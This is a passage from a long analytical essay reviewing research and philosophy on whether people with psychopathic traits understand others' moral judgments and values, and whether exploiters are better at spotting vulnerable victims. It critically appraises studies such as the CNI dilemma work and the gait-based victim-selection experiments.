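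This experiment can't support a claim that strong. A comparison of 14 people with 35 will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, and most differences in this research are smaller than that. In four of the dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men endorsed the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often, but with so few of them, this could have been chance.

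Another problem is that Cima and colleagues, according to their methods section, asked "Would you X?" rather than whether X is right. A man could answer no because he knows it is wrong or because he fears prison. They also have little direct evidence that the men did not care. The psychopathic men's levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly during a stress test, which is a sign of weak reactions to stress but does not measure their attitude to morality.

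Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether actions in moral dilemmas would be acceptable and whether they would take them. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. Half of the students answered the question about acceptability first, and half answered it second.

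Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person (p = .048), but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable (p = .945). The interpersonal and affective traits accounted for the difference. A score ten points higher on the questions measuring these traits, which are scored from 16 to 64, was associated with about 50% higher odds of saying "I would". The odds of calling the act acceptable were only about 9% higher, well within the range of chance.

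These results fit the idea of someone who shares other people's moral standards but doesn't follow them. However, the evidence is thin. The first result is barely statistically significant, and Tassy and colleagues did not directly test whether psychopathic traits were more strongly linked to choice than to judgment. All the participants were students, 91 of the 102 were women, and few are likely to have had severe psychopathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders that also separated judging from choosing, found no meaningful link between total PCL-R scores and moral decisions, although individual facets were linked to them.

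The evidence on everyday wrongs is also mixed. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people judged how wrong it would be to harm others in ordinary situations, and their judgments were not significantly associated with psychopathic traits. But the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a study by Fede and colleagues in which people with high psychopathy scores judged acts such as theft and prostitution to be less wrong than other people did.

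Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of .16 between psychopathy and unusual decisions in moral dilemmas, mostly in the utilitarian direction. This correlation is about as small as the theory-of-mind deficit that Song and colleagues found, and far too small for Cima and colleagues to have had much chance of detecting it.

The correlation was .10 for tests of moral reasoning, in which people consider, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rank the reasons that matter most. Results varied widely between studies, and in one from 1977, psychopathic participants scored higher than the others. Marshall and colleagues found "at best modest support" for the common belief that people with psychopathy fail to understand moral principles.

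A 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues was even more sceptical, finding "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of observable deficits in moral judgment. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski object that the only dilemma studies it covered were ones that used the traditional method (reprinted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2022). They argue that a better method shows substantial differences.

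### Separating consequences from norms

Answers under the traditional method are hard to interpret because the same answer can have several causes. Someone who would push the man off the bridge may care a lot about the five people on the track, may not mind killing the one, or may prefer doing something to doing nothing, whatever the situation.

Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model to separate these possibilities. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains the model with a dilemma in which you run a hospital in a developing country and a foreign student has caught a rare virus. The dilemma has four versions, which differ in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act and whether the act does more good than harm.

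The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person says no with probability I, out of a general preference for inaction, and otherwise says yes. The probability that the answer follows neither and the person says yes is r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

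| What you could do | What the virus does to others | The norm | Probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the student a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Forbids it | C + r |
| Give her the same drug | Causes stomach cramps | Forbids it | r |
| Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading the virus | Causes stomach cramps | Requires it | C + (1 − C)N + r |
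| Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Kills children and old people | Requires it | (1 − C)N + r |

Suppose a group says yes 40%, 20%, 80% and 60% of the time in these four versions. The first figure minus the second gives C, which is .2. The fourth minus the second gives (1 − C)N, which is .4, so N is .5. Since r is .2, I must also be .5. Real answers don't fit this neatly, so researchers use many dilemmas and choose the values that best fit all the answers. Gawronski and Ng stress that C, N and I describe patterns in people's answers, not the thinking behind them.

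When Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that had used the model, people with more psychopathic traits had much lower values of N (a correlation of −.454) and slightly lower values of C (−.147) and I (−.163). Their answers depend a lot less than other people's on whether the act breaks a norm, and a little less on its consequences. So they are not especially concerned with the greater good, although the trolley results might suggest they are.

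*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people by Luke, Neumann and Gawronski, measured the four facets of psychopathy separately. According to Gawronski and Ng, it found that the weaker response to norms is associated mainly with the affective and interpersonal traits.

These findings are mostly about people's own standards. Someone may be willing to let the student die and still know that nearly everyone else would be horrified.

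### What would society say?

Luke and Gawronski (2021) tested this directly in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*. They gave CNI dilemmas to 337 American online workers, asking some whether they personally found each act acceptable and the others whether society would.

If people high in psychopathy know what society thinks but disagree with it, they should give unusual answers when asked for their own views and ordinary ones when asked for society's. If they misunderstand what society thinks, their answers should be equally unusual in both cases.

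The results differed for the three parts of the model:

| Part of the model | Where people high in psychopathy differed from others |
|---|---|
| Consequences (C) | Mainly in what they thought society accepts |
| Norms (N) | Both in what they thought society accepts and in their own standards |
| Preference for inaction (I) | In their own standards, with a similar view of society's |

Only the result for inaction fits the idea that people with psychopathy know the rules but don't care. On consequences and norms, people with more psychopathic traits also seemed to have a different idea of what society accepts. They thought society's judgment of an act depended less on whether it did more good than harm or whether it broke a moral norm. A manipulator with this view might expect people to excuse acts they would actually condemn.

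This is the most direct evidence that people high in psychopathy have weaker verdict knowledge, and it has serious problems. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, reanalysed the data and looked at the versions in which the norm and the consequences both favour the act or both oppose it. In one example, the drug would kill the student to spare others stomach cramps, so hardly anyone should say yes. People with higher psychopathy scores often gave answers that went against both the norm and the consequences. Those with the highest scores said yes about as often when both opposed the act as when both favoured it.

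Such people may have no moral sense at all, or they may have been clicking without reading. Someone who answers at random says yes equally often in all four versions, so their C and N scores in the model are both zero. Careless answers would have this effect whether the question was about society or about the person's own standards. Luke and Gawronski treat a difference that appears equally under both questions as a sign of misunderstanding society, but it could also come from carelessness.

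Carelessness can't explain all the results. If it did, the gap in N would be the same under both questions. The researchers concluded that personal standards also contributed to the gap. But the results that carelessness can't explain concern what people themselves accept. Careless answers could have produced the results about what people think society accepts, which matter most for a manipulator.

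Baron and Goodwin put more weight on another explanation, that some dilemmas are ambiguous. In one, a surgeon could end the life support of a man in a coma and use his organs to spare five accident victims serious lifelong health problems. The researchers classify this as doing more harm than good. A participant might reasonably disagree, since people who need a transplant can be very ill and the man is unlikely to wake up. If people high in psychopathy more often interpret such cases in their own way, they will seem less sensitive to norms or consequences even if they are not. Baron and Goodwin's own simple model, which allowed for ambiguity, exactly matched the answers of 77% of participants, compared with 9% for the CNI model, although its average squared error was larger.

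The design also doesn't check accuracy. Researchers can only tell whether someone is right about what society accepts by comparing his predictions with what a representative group of people say. C and N measure only how strongly his predictions depend on consequences and norms. Someone who thinks society cares little about norms could be mistaken or more realistic than everyone else.

Even if the misunderstanding is real, it may arise because people often assume that others share their standards. A person who sees little wrong with breaking a promise may expect others to feel the same, and would then give similar answers to both of Luke and Gawronski's questions. The cause matters little to a victim or a manipulator, since the predictions would be wrong either way.

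It is hard to say how Luke and Gawronski's result fits with that of Aharoni and colleagues, because the two studies differ so much. Aharoni and colleagues tested offenders on clear-cut acts and told them how many belonged in each category, whereas Luke and Gawronski tested members of the public on dilemmas that divide people. People high in psychopathy may know which acts nearly everyone condemns but be less sure where others would draw the line in a difficult case. The first kind of knowledge is enough for a swindler who sticks to familiar tricks, but he needs the second to guess, for example, whether a widow's daughter would see her mother's large "loan" to him as generous or call the police.

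### The wrongness of frightening people

People with psychopathy may also have a more specific gap in their knowledge. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, noticed that most studies of psychopathy and morality ask about physical harm. Anyone can learn that injuring people is against the rules, but judging how bad it is to frighten someone may depend more on appreciating what fear is like. People with psychopathy have trouble recognizing fear in others' faces and voices.

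In Cardinale and Marsh's first study, 40 people rated how acceptable it was to make various remarks to someone. Some remarks were frightening, such as "You better watch your back", and others were likely to cause anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable (r = .35). Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to answers on a questionnaire about how much physical harm matters in moral judgment (r = −.13). With only 40 people, the difference between these two correlations may be due to chance, and Cardinale and Marsh acknowledge that the two measures are hard to compare.

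They therefore wrote eight scenarios, each with four versions in which the victim is hurt, frightened, both or neither, and kept everything else the same. Psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear but had very little effect on judgments about physical harm. In a third study, the judgments about fear also predicted instrumental aggression, which is aggression people use to get something they want.

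These are participants' own judgments, but those in the first study also predicted which emotion each remark would cause in another person and in themselves. Participants with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that the frightening remarks would frighten them (r = −.38). They also seemed less likely to say that the remarks would frighten someone else (r = −.29), although this could be chance. Participants' expectations about their own feelings statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathic traits and finding the remarks acceptable, so those with more of these traits may have been judging by how little the remarks would bother them.

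Cardinale and Marsh recount a prison interview in which a psychopathic sex offender explained why he felt no empathy for his victims. He said he knew they were frightened but did not really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant. A man like this can foresee that a threat will scare someone, and may have learned that people disapprove of threats. But he may misjudge how seriously people take threats, and so how likely a victim is to tell someone.

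## Does knowing people's moral judgments amount to understanding their values?

A fraudster may know that the widow he writes to would consider his scheme theft, but still have no idea why she wants her church to have her money. If so, he can't say what she would do if the parish merged with another. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people with psychopathy lack this kind of understanding, usually to settle whether such people deserve blame.

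### Words without meaning

The idea goes back to Cleckley. According to Baxter (2017), he based his account on detailed studies of 13 asylum patients who seemed lucid and had no delusions but could not manage their lives. Cleckley thought they suffered from a "general devaluation of life" and coined the term "semantic disorder" for the lack of meaning he saw in their view of the world. They could talk about love or shame as fluently as anyone, but he believed the words meant little to them. In 1962 the psychologists Johns and Quay wrote that psychopaths know the words but not the music, a phrase that writers on psychopathy still repeat.

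The phrase could mean two things. Someone might not know what grief is like for another person, including what brings it on, how long it lasts and what a grieving person can't bear to do. Or he might know all of this and feel nothing. Only the first is a gap in knowledge. It is hard to tell from Cleckley's cases which he had found, because he inferred the lack of meaning largely from how his patients lived, and people who understood everything but felt nothing might live in much the same way. Most of these patients had ended up in the asylum after a series of petty, impulsive crimes, and they were not skilled manipulators.

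The philosopher Antony Duff defended a version of the first reading in "Psychopathy and Moral Understanding" (1977). In *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, Ramplin and Ayob (2017) summarize his view as saying that people with psychopathy lack what they would need to take part in moral life, much as colour-blind people lack what they would need to take a full part in talk about colours.

Ramplin and Ayob explain this view by noting that we can describe the same action in factual or moral terms. A man who lies to his girlfriend so he can live off her knows what he is doing in the factual sense, or he couldn't do it so well. But on this view he can't grasp that deceiving her is wrong, so he sees no reason to stop himself. If he can't recognize moral reasons, we can't fairly hold him responsible for ignoring them.

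A man who can't tell red from green can learn that ripe tomatoes and stop signs are red. He will get by in most conversations about colour, but he will have to guess the colour of an unfamiliar jumper. If blindness to moral reasons is similar, someone who has it should do well on moral cases he has heard people discuss and badly on new ones. The offenders with high scores on the affective facet, who did worse on the forced-choice moral task, may be an example of this.

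But people can often work out from someone's reasons what she will value, whereas nobody can work out the colour of a jumper from its shape. Anyone who knows that the widow gives out of gratitude to the congregation can work out what she will want if the parish merges. They don't need to have felt gratitude themselves, although that might help them realize how strong hers is.

### Knowing a reason and accepting it

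When philosophers say that people with psychopathy lack moral understanding, they often count caring as part of that understanding. Malatesti's *Moral Understanding in the Psychopath* gives a minimal definition of moral understanding as the ability to recognize that people should consider the interests of others when they act. A swindler could lack this ability and still know exactly what his victim's interests are.

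The philosopher John Deigh addressed this possibility in 1995. In his account, which draws on Kant, people who judge morally ask whether they could want everyone in their situation to act as they intend to. To answer, they have to recognize that other people have interests and goals that those people regard as good. Deigh noticed that this recognition is not enough, because a man can have it and still think that only his own goals count. As Ramplin and Ayob explain, such a man can consistently believe that nobody should interfere with him and that he may interfere with anybody, because he does not regard other people's situations as relevantly like his own.

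Deigh therefore thought that moral judgment also requires a mature form of empathy, in which people weigh others' goals against their own and look for a fair way to settle conflicts between them. Malatesti draws out two hypotheses about where psychopathy might interfere with this. People with psychopathy may never come to understand other people's interests and reasons properly, or they may fall back on their own point of view because they can't handle several conflicting ones and see no need to reconcile them.

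If the first hypothesis is right, the fraudster doesn't know what the church means to the widow, whereas under the second he may know very well. He would take her money without remorse in either case, so we can't tell from his behaviour which hypothesis is true.

Ramplin and Ayob invent a patient, John, who argues with his brother and then lets the brother's dog out, first taking off its collar so that nobody can return it. John evidently knows that his brother loves the dog and that losing it for good will hurt him more than losing it for an afternoon. Ramplin and Ayob point out that John may still not see causing the permanent loss as morally worse. A fictional case isn't evidence of what real people with psychopathy know, but it illustrates how spite often depends on knowing what someone values.

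The same ambiguity affects a more recent argument in Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*. Baxter argues that we can't hold people responsible for failing to act on reasons they are unable to recognize as reasons. In Baxter's view, people with psychopathy can't recognize reasons that come from others' needs and concerns, so they are not responsible for ignoring them. Explaining to them why other people's needs should concern them would be like describing colours to someone who sees in black and white.

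This could mean either that the fraudster doesn't realize that the widow's debt to her neighbours gives *her* a reason to leave them money, or that he doesn't see it as giving *him* a reason to leave the money alone. Baxter's argument needs only the second, because the ability he thinks is missing is the ability to see others as valuable. Talbert (2021) quotes a similar claim by the philosopher Dana Nelkin, that people with psychopathy do not understand other people's interests as reasons for action except as a means to something else. Someone like that might still learn other people's reasons very well if he found them useful.

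### What the victim loses

Levy has an argument that bears more directly on knowledge. It is meant to show that some people with psychopathy deserve less blame than other offenders, because they don't fully understand what they are doing to people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is a being who thinks of herself as continuing through time and has plans and projects. The most serious of these express her idea of what a good life contains.
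2. Harming a person interferes with her ability to shape her life in this way. Most animals can suffer, but nobody can harm them in this further way.
3. An offender can intend this kind of harm, or see it as a reason to hold back, only if he grasps what it is to be a person.
4. Grasping this very probably requires "mental time travel", which means reliving one's own past and imagining one's own future from the inside.
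5. Some people with psychopathy are bad at mental time travel.
6. They therefore have a poor grasp of what their victims lose.

If this is right, such people have a gap in their knowledge of reasons. A fraudster with this gap might know that the widow will be upset to lose her savings, but he would not understand that he has also spoiled something she has worked towards for years and sees as completing her life with her husband.

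The fourth premise is the weakest. Vividly imagining their own future may well help people understand what plans mean to others, but a man who can't picture himself at seventy can still know that his neighbour is saving for retirement and will be desperate if the money disappears. He can learn this the way he learns other facts about his neighbour. Levy might reply that the man has only a thin idea of what it is to have a plan. Levy would then need to explain what mistakes this thin idea would lead the man to make, but he is writing about blame and doesn't address that.

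The evidence for the fifth premise is mostly indirect. Levy cites two studies in which people with psychopathy remembered emotional material less well than others did, but concedes that the cause may not be poor memory. Most people remember something better when it moves them, and people with psychopathy may not get this benefit. Levy also points to their impulsiveness and lack of realistic goals. One prisoner listed four careers for his interviewers, including surgery and architecture, though he was qualified for none. Perhaps he couldn't imagine the years of training, but grandiosity and lying are both on the checklist, so he may also have been boasting or making fun of the interviewers.

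Levy's other evidence comes from a 2011 study by Petrican and Burris of people who feel stuck in the present and unhappy about how little control they have over time. These people were worse at recalling events from their own lives, more willing to put their own wellbeing ahead of their partner's, and scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative behaviour. Levy warns against relying on this too much, because Petrican and Burris were not studying psychopathy directly.

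### What offenders say about their victims

Levy cites remarks that Robert Hare collected from offenders. One man said that the person he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Another, who had conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, thought they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. To Levy, these men seem not to have appreciated that their victims had lives, with plans that the crime had interrupted or ended. He doubts that they had merely misread their victims' emotions.

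The remarks have other possible explanations. The first may be a cruel joke, since a dead man cannot apply the lesson. The second almost suggests the opposite of what Levy takes from it. To think that the women got their money's worth, the man had to believe they valued his company. He may have understood their loneliness well and used it afterwards as an excuse. People with dark traits tend to hold beliefs that justify what they do, and such beliefs can be based on something true about the victim.

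We also don't know how typical these remarks are. An author who wants to show readers what psychopathy is like will naturally choose the most chilling things he has heard, so prisoners who said something ordinary, or something perceptive about their victims, are less likely to appear in the book.

Jalava and Griffiths, in *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), argue that several philosophers, perhaps following social scientists, have systematically misinterpreted or simplified the psychological data in ways that support their conclusions about responsibility. They examine case studies, the moral/conventional task, experiments on learning to fear things, and tests of recognizing emotions in faces. They conclude that the data do not support the view that people with psychopathy have major impairments in the abilities moral reasoning requires. Larsen likewise notes that, on one interpretation,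 the studies of moral judgment seem to falsify theories that missing emotions cause psychopathic behaviour.

Jalava and Griffiths's criticism weakens any argument that starts from what "the psychopath" supposedly can't understand, including Duff's and Levy's. But poor evidence of a deficit doesn't show that people with psychopathy understand other people's values well, and the experiments Jalava and Griffiths discuss were not designed to measure knowledge of reasons.

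Levy also limits the argument in a way that matters for manipulation. Some people with psychopathy carry out long-term plans, and Levy accepts that they seem to have fewer problems with mental time travel, or may have found ways around them. These people are also more likely to be skilled manipulators. A man who spends eight months gaining a widow's trust before he mentions money can evidently plan ahead, so the argument gives us no reason to think he fails to grasp what he is taking from her. The argument applies best to impulsive, violent offenders, whom few people would have expected to have much insight.

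### Learning reasons from the outside

Even if empathy is the usual way to understand what matters to people, there may be others. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols argued in 2007 that people with psychopathy could acquire moral knowledge without appreciating other people's suffering. As Levy explains, not all morality is about suffering. Some moral rules may rest on ideas about virtue, for example, or on what a god commands, and someone unmoved by distress might still grasp these.

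Levy concedes that people can learn the rules in other ways but denies that this always gives them moral knowledge. To know that something is true, you have to believe it. Someone who can say which acts other people call wrong, but doesn't think any of them are, knows something about how people use the word "wrong". Levy predicts that, if asked the right questions and given no reason to make a good impression, people with psychopathy would deny that some of these rules bind them.

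This seems a fair point about morality, but it hardly limits a manipulator. The fraudster needs true beliefs about the widow's reasons, and he can sincerely hold those beliefs without accepting the reasons himself.

Levy's anthropologist, who knows a community's rules without accepting them, could manage with only the rules. Real anthropologists usually want to know what the rules are for, which helps them with cases the rules don't cover. Suppose a community forbids its members to eat a certain fish, and a trader arrives with a kind that is new to them. A visitor who has only memorized the list of forbidden foods can't tell whether people will eat it, but one who has learned that they avoid the forbidden fish because it feeds near their ancestors' graves can ask where the new one was caught.

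The visitor doesn't have to believe in ancestral spirits to work this out. So people can learn the reasons behind values they don't share, as historians of dead religions do. But the visitor has probably lost someone, felt that some places deserve respect and been angry when others ignored this. She can use these experiences to guess how strongly the community feels and what else would offend it. Levy mentions a related difference: the anthropologist believes that some moral rules apply to her and give her a reason not to distress her hosts, while nothing like this is true of the person with psychopathy. The example therefore shows that an outsider to one set of values can understand them, but it doesn't show that someone who cares about very little can.

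For this we would need evidence about people who lack the relevant feelings. Malatesti cites the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, who argued in 2002 that some autistic adults have a deficit in empathy like that of people with psychopathy, yet can work out by reasoning that other people's interests matter as their own do. If so, reasoning can partly substitute for feeling. But the comparison is doubtful because the study of young British adults described earlier found opposite patterns for autistic and psychopathic traits, so Kennett's autistic adults may have had the feelings that people with psychopathy lack.

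People with psychopathy may also find it harder than others to learn by reasoning and observation. Malatesti reports that they tend to stick with a response that used to be rewarded even after it starts to be punished. A manipulator with this problem could have an accurate picture of his victim and keep relying on it after her priorities have changed.

However, he can also ask her, and learn things he couldn't learn by watching. People often explain their reasons to friends without being pressed. The main obstacle may be that many people can't fully explain why something matters to them, or have never had to think about which of two things matters more. An observer then has to fill in what they leave out, which is where a lack of similar feelings is most likely to mislead him. The same problem may arise for an AI that has learned about human life mainly from what people write.

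### What makes an act wrong?

Ramplin and Ayob cite findings by James Blair and colleagues that people with psychopathy generally regard moral transgressions as more serious than breaches of convention, as most people do. But when they explain why, people with psychopathy are far less likely than others to mention the victim, even though most people would consider the effect on the victim the main reason.

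The philosopher Jonathan Glover found something similar when he interviewed patients with psychopathy in a high-security hospital. According to Ramplin and Ayob, the patients had a morality of sorts, which emphasized fairness and rights but was not based on empathy. Much of it consisted of rules set by authority figures. For example, they might think it wrong to swear because their parents had forbidden it.

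Other researchers have asked offenders which values matter to them, using a theory that divides morality into five areas: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity. The SPSP article reports that imprisoned adults with more psychopathic traits gave less weight than other prisoners to care and fairness, but the same weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Levy cites Aharoni and colleagues for a similar result. Juvenile offenders who were callous and lacked empathy gave less weight to all five.

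The low score for fairness seems to conflict with Glover's interviews. Perhaps his patients cared mainly about being treated fairly themselves, and much less about treating others fairly. This would fit one of the examples that Ramplin and Ayob give, which is that the patients expected equal treatment.

None of these researchers asked the participants to explain other people's judgments. Someone who never mentions victims when he gives his own reasons may still know that other people would. But if he assumes that they think as he does, he will misjudge how they react to acts that are legal but harm someone. Suppose the fraudster thinks that theft is wrong because the law forbids it, and assumes that everyone sees it this way. He abandons the forged letter and persuades the widow to sign a contract that is legal but will ruin her. Since he has broken no law, he expects her daughter to be annoyed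 at worst, and he is astonished when she tells the whole congregation what he has done.

### Testing understanding with new cases

What manipulative people say is an unreliable guide to what they understand. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* warns that when people with psychopathy call murder or assault wrong, they may be using moral language strategically. It distinguishes knowing that society or the law prohibits an act from appreciating that the act is wrong, and proposes looking for this appreciation in people's implicit moral attitudes. Those attitudes might be good evidence of whether someone is blameworthy, but they are less helpful for judging whether he understands other people's values, because he can understand those values without having such attitudes himself.

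A better test would be whether people can predict someone's judgments in cases they have never discussed. Getting twenty such predictions right is harder than pretending to have a conscience. Luke and Gawronski's study came closest to this test when it asked people what society would accept in unfamiliar dilemmas. However, the questions were about society in general rather than a particular person, and there was no record of the right answers.

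Researchers could interview older people about what they plan to do with their money and why, then ask each of them how twenty hypothetical changes in circumstances would affect those plans. Other participants, with varying levels of psychopathic traits, would watch an interview and predict that person's answers. The cases should come in pairs that look alike but involve different reasons. For example, a widow's congregation might move to a new building in one case, while a different congregation takes over her church's building in the other. A participant who has learned only that she "loves her church" would have no basis for predicting different answers.

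The scoring would have to account for correct answers that don't depend on knowing the widow. Suppose most older people would give the same answer as her in 12 of the 20 cases. A participant who knows how older people generally think, but has ignored everything she said, could get 12 right. If he gets 16, the extra four suggest that he has learned something about her. He might also score well because he shares her views, so the researchers should ask what he would do in her place and look closely at the cases where his own answer differs from hers.

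Researchers could also offer half of the participants money for each correct prediction. If people with psychopathy read others only when they have something to gain, they should do about as well as everyone else when they are paid and worse when they are not. If they do worse even with payment, and mainly on the new cases, Duff's comparison with colour-blindness will be much more plausible. Letting participants question the widow first would make the test more realistic, and their questions could also show what kind of knowledge they want. One participant might ask when she last saw her solicitor, for example, while another might ask who was with her when her husband died.

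A fraudster who correctly predicted nearly all of a victim's moral judgments would know enough to manage the victim's estate as the victim would have wanted. Philosophers who think that real understanding includes caring would still not accept those predictions as proof of understanding, and they could be right about what the word means.

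## Are people who exploit others better at reading them?

In the tests described so far, people interpret a character in a story or film, or judge whether an act is wrong. A con artist has to read a real stranger, and many people believe that predators are especially good at this. For example, in its description of a book on Machiavellian people by the psychologist Tamás Bereczkei, the publisher refers to their "penetrating, rational, and sober mind" and says their talent can enchant us.

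The belief that exploiters are better at reading people is understandable, because we mostly hear about manipulators who succeeded, and a victim may find it less humiliating to think that an expert saw through her than that she fell for something he tries on everyone. If the belief is true, people with more dark traits should form more accurate impressions of strangers. Psychologists have tested this with conversations, film clips, photographs and footage of people walking down corridors.

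### First impressions

*Dispositional malevolence and impression formation* (Rogers et al., 2018) studied 412 students who met in small groups. The students talked briefly in pairs, with no set topic, and then gave their impressions of each partner, so every student both judged others and was judged.

The researchers were interested in distinctive accuracy, which is how well a judge picks up what sets one person apart from others. Most students are fairly friendly, so a judge who calls everyone friendly will usually be right without learning anything about them individually. A distinctively accurate judge has to notice, for example, that one partner is more anxious than most people and another is unusually tidy.

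Students who scored higher on the dark tetrad traits saw their partners with less distinctive accuracy and more negatively. Their partners also saw them less accurately and more negatively. Both results could come from how the conversation went. If a student was guarded or talked only about himself, neither person would have learned much about the other, and he may have judged poorly because he had little to go on.

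These students also had nothing to gain from understanding their partners. If people with dark traits read others only when they benefit from it, a chat in a psychology study is unlikely to show their full ability. The result is still evidence against the idea that they have a natural insight into people that they use automatically.

### Seeing weakness everywhere

Pamela Black's 2013 thesis at the University of British Columbia, *The Dark Triad and interpersonal assessment of vulnerability*, found little evidence that people with high dark triad scores are better at judging the traits that make someone vulnerable, a skill they could have even if they judged character poorly in general. Few of the results on accuracy were statistically significant, and in those that were, people with dark traits did worse. They consistently relied on particular cues and tended to see other people as disagreeable,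 anxious, depressed and low in self-esteem.

A person can use a cue consistently and still misread people. A man who takes every quiet voice as a sign of low self-esteem will misjudge people who speak quietly for other reasons.

Someone who sees weakness everywhere could also gain an undeserved reputation for insight. Suppose three people in a group of ten are anxious and easily led, and a swindler thinks all ten are. He approaches everyone, and those three give him money. They will say he knew exactly whom to pick. The other seven have nothing to report, so nobody hears about his mistakes.

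In *The Dark Triad*, a thesis at Edinburgh Napier University (Chung, 2017), 78 people watched two-minute clips of pairs working together while sitting back to back. In one task, a speaker described a route on a map so that the partner could draw it. In the other, the speaker described an elaborate dress, which the partner later had to pick out from similar pictures. The viewers rated both members of each pair on self-esteem, assertiveness, anxiety, depression and empathy, and chose which of the two would be easier to take advantage of.

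The judges largely agreed with one another about all five traits. But when Chung compared their ratings with how the people in the clips had described themselves, the judges as a group were accurate only about assertiveness. So people can agree about what a stranger is like and still be wrong, or at least disagree with how the stranger sees themselves.

Dark triad scores were unrelated to overall accuracy. People higher in Machiavellianism were slightly better at choosing the more vulnerable member of each pair (a correlation of .22, p = .049), while psychopathy had almost no correlation with this ability (.02). The Machiavellianism result may be due to chance, because it is based on only three choices per judge and is one of dozens of correlations that Chung tested.

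The detailed results in Chung's study don't support its abstract's claim that people with dark traits generally tend to see everyone as vulnerable. Judges' dark triad scores were not significantly related to their average ratings of all eight people. Judges higher in psychopathy tended to rate the more vulnerable people as having lower self-esteem (−.25) and being easier to manipulate (.23), but they showed no such tendency with the less vulnerable people. This could reflect some real sensitivity to weakness, although the correlations are small.

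Manipulators also need to know when someone is deceiving them, for instance when a suspicious victim is playing along. In *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, 207 people tried to tell lies from true statements and were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. People with stronger dark traits were no more accurate. Those higher in psychopathy were more confident in their judgments (r = .20), and this unfounded confidence might impress others.

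### The way people walk

The main evidence for the folk belief comes from studies of how people walk. In *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability* (Wheeler, Book and Costello, 2009), 47 male students at a Canadian university watched 12 short clips, each of one person walking. They imagined that they were muggers and rated how good a victim each person would make, from 1 to 10.

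In *Psychopathy and Perception of Vulnerability to Criminal Victimization* (Dinkins and Jones, 2021), half of the people in the clips had reported past victimization at least as serious as bullying. A student was right if he rated one of these people above 5, or anyone else at 5 or below. Students with more psychopathic traits were right more often, with a correlation of .38. The sample was only 47, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about .10 to .60, so the real relationship could be strong or very weak.

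The high scorers apparently couldn't say which cues they had used. In *Psychopathy and Victim Selection* (2013), Book, Costello and Camilleri showed the same clips to violent offenders in a Canadian maximum-security prison, and those higher in psychopathy were again more accurate. But these inmates also mentioned the person's walk as a reason for their ratings, while other inmates were more likely to mention sex, build or ability to fight back, according to *Inmates higher in interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy* (2015) from Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy.

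The agreement between the results is encouraging because inmates and students are very different groups. But both groups judged the same 12 people. If the six victims happened to share an unusual trait, such as being shorter or more nervous about the camera, it would affect both experiments in the same way.

Dinkins and Jones therefore made 32 new eight-second clips and had 247 students watch 16 of them. They also chose a psychopathy questionnaire that doesn't ask about crimes, in case the earlier participants had learned to spot victims through experience. Overall, psychopathic traits were unrelated to accuracy (r = −.06).

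Dinkins and Jones nonetheless describe their findings as largely confirming the earlier ones, because psychopathic traits correlated positively with accuracy when White men judged White men (.25) and when Black men judged Black men (.64, from only 10 observers). They had calculated at least 20 such correlations for different combinations of observers and walkers. Four were statistically significant, and in two of those, more psychopathic observers did worse. White men with psychopathic traits were no better than others at judging White women, although eight of the 12 people in the original clips were women. This looks more like a failed replication with some chance findings in subgroups than a success.

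Yet *Identifying vulnerability to violence* (Ritchie, Blais and colleagues, 2018) did find the effect with female walkers. In the experiment, 291 students watched eight clips of women filmed from behind. Men with more psychopathic traits were more accurate, but women with such traits were not. Accuracy went with the lifestyle and antisocial traits, whereas Book and colleagues report that it went with the interpersonal and affective traits in the original experiment. Because the effect appears in different groups of people and with different traits from one study to the next, it may not be a single skill, or may not be real.

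People can also identify more victims without being better at telling them from nonvictims. Denardo Roney, Falkenbach and Aveson (2021), in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, showed members of the public clips of victims, nonvictims and victims who had studied self-defence. People with more psychopathic traits were better at recognizing the victims who had studied self-defence, whom most people missed. But they also mistook more of the nonvictims for victims, so they seem to have been readier to call anyone a victim.

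A bias like this can raise someone's score without any gain in insight. Suppose two men each watch 100 victims and 100 nonvictims. One is cautious and labels 31 of the victims and 7 of the nonvictims as vulnerable. He is right about 31 victims and 93 nonvictims, or 62% of the 200 people. The other man sees the same differences between people but needs less evidence to call someone vulnerable. He labels 69 of the victims and 31 of the nonvictims as vulnerable, so he is right about 69 people in each group, or 69% overall. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, the two men are equally good at telling victims from nonvictims.

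Most people may be reluctant to label someone a victim, since participants in Denardo Roney and colleagues' study were best at recognizing nonvictims. Wheeler and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their high scorers may have been better at telling victims from nonvictims, or just more inclined to judge everyone vulnerable to mugging.

### What does a predator learn from a walk?

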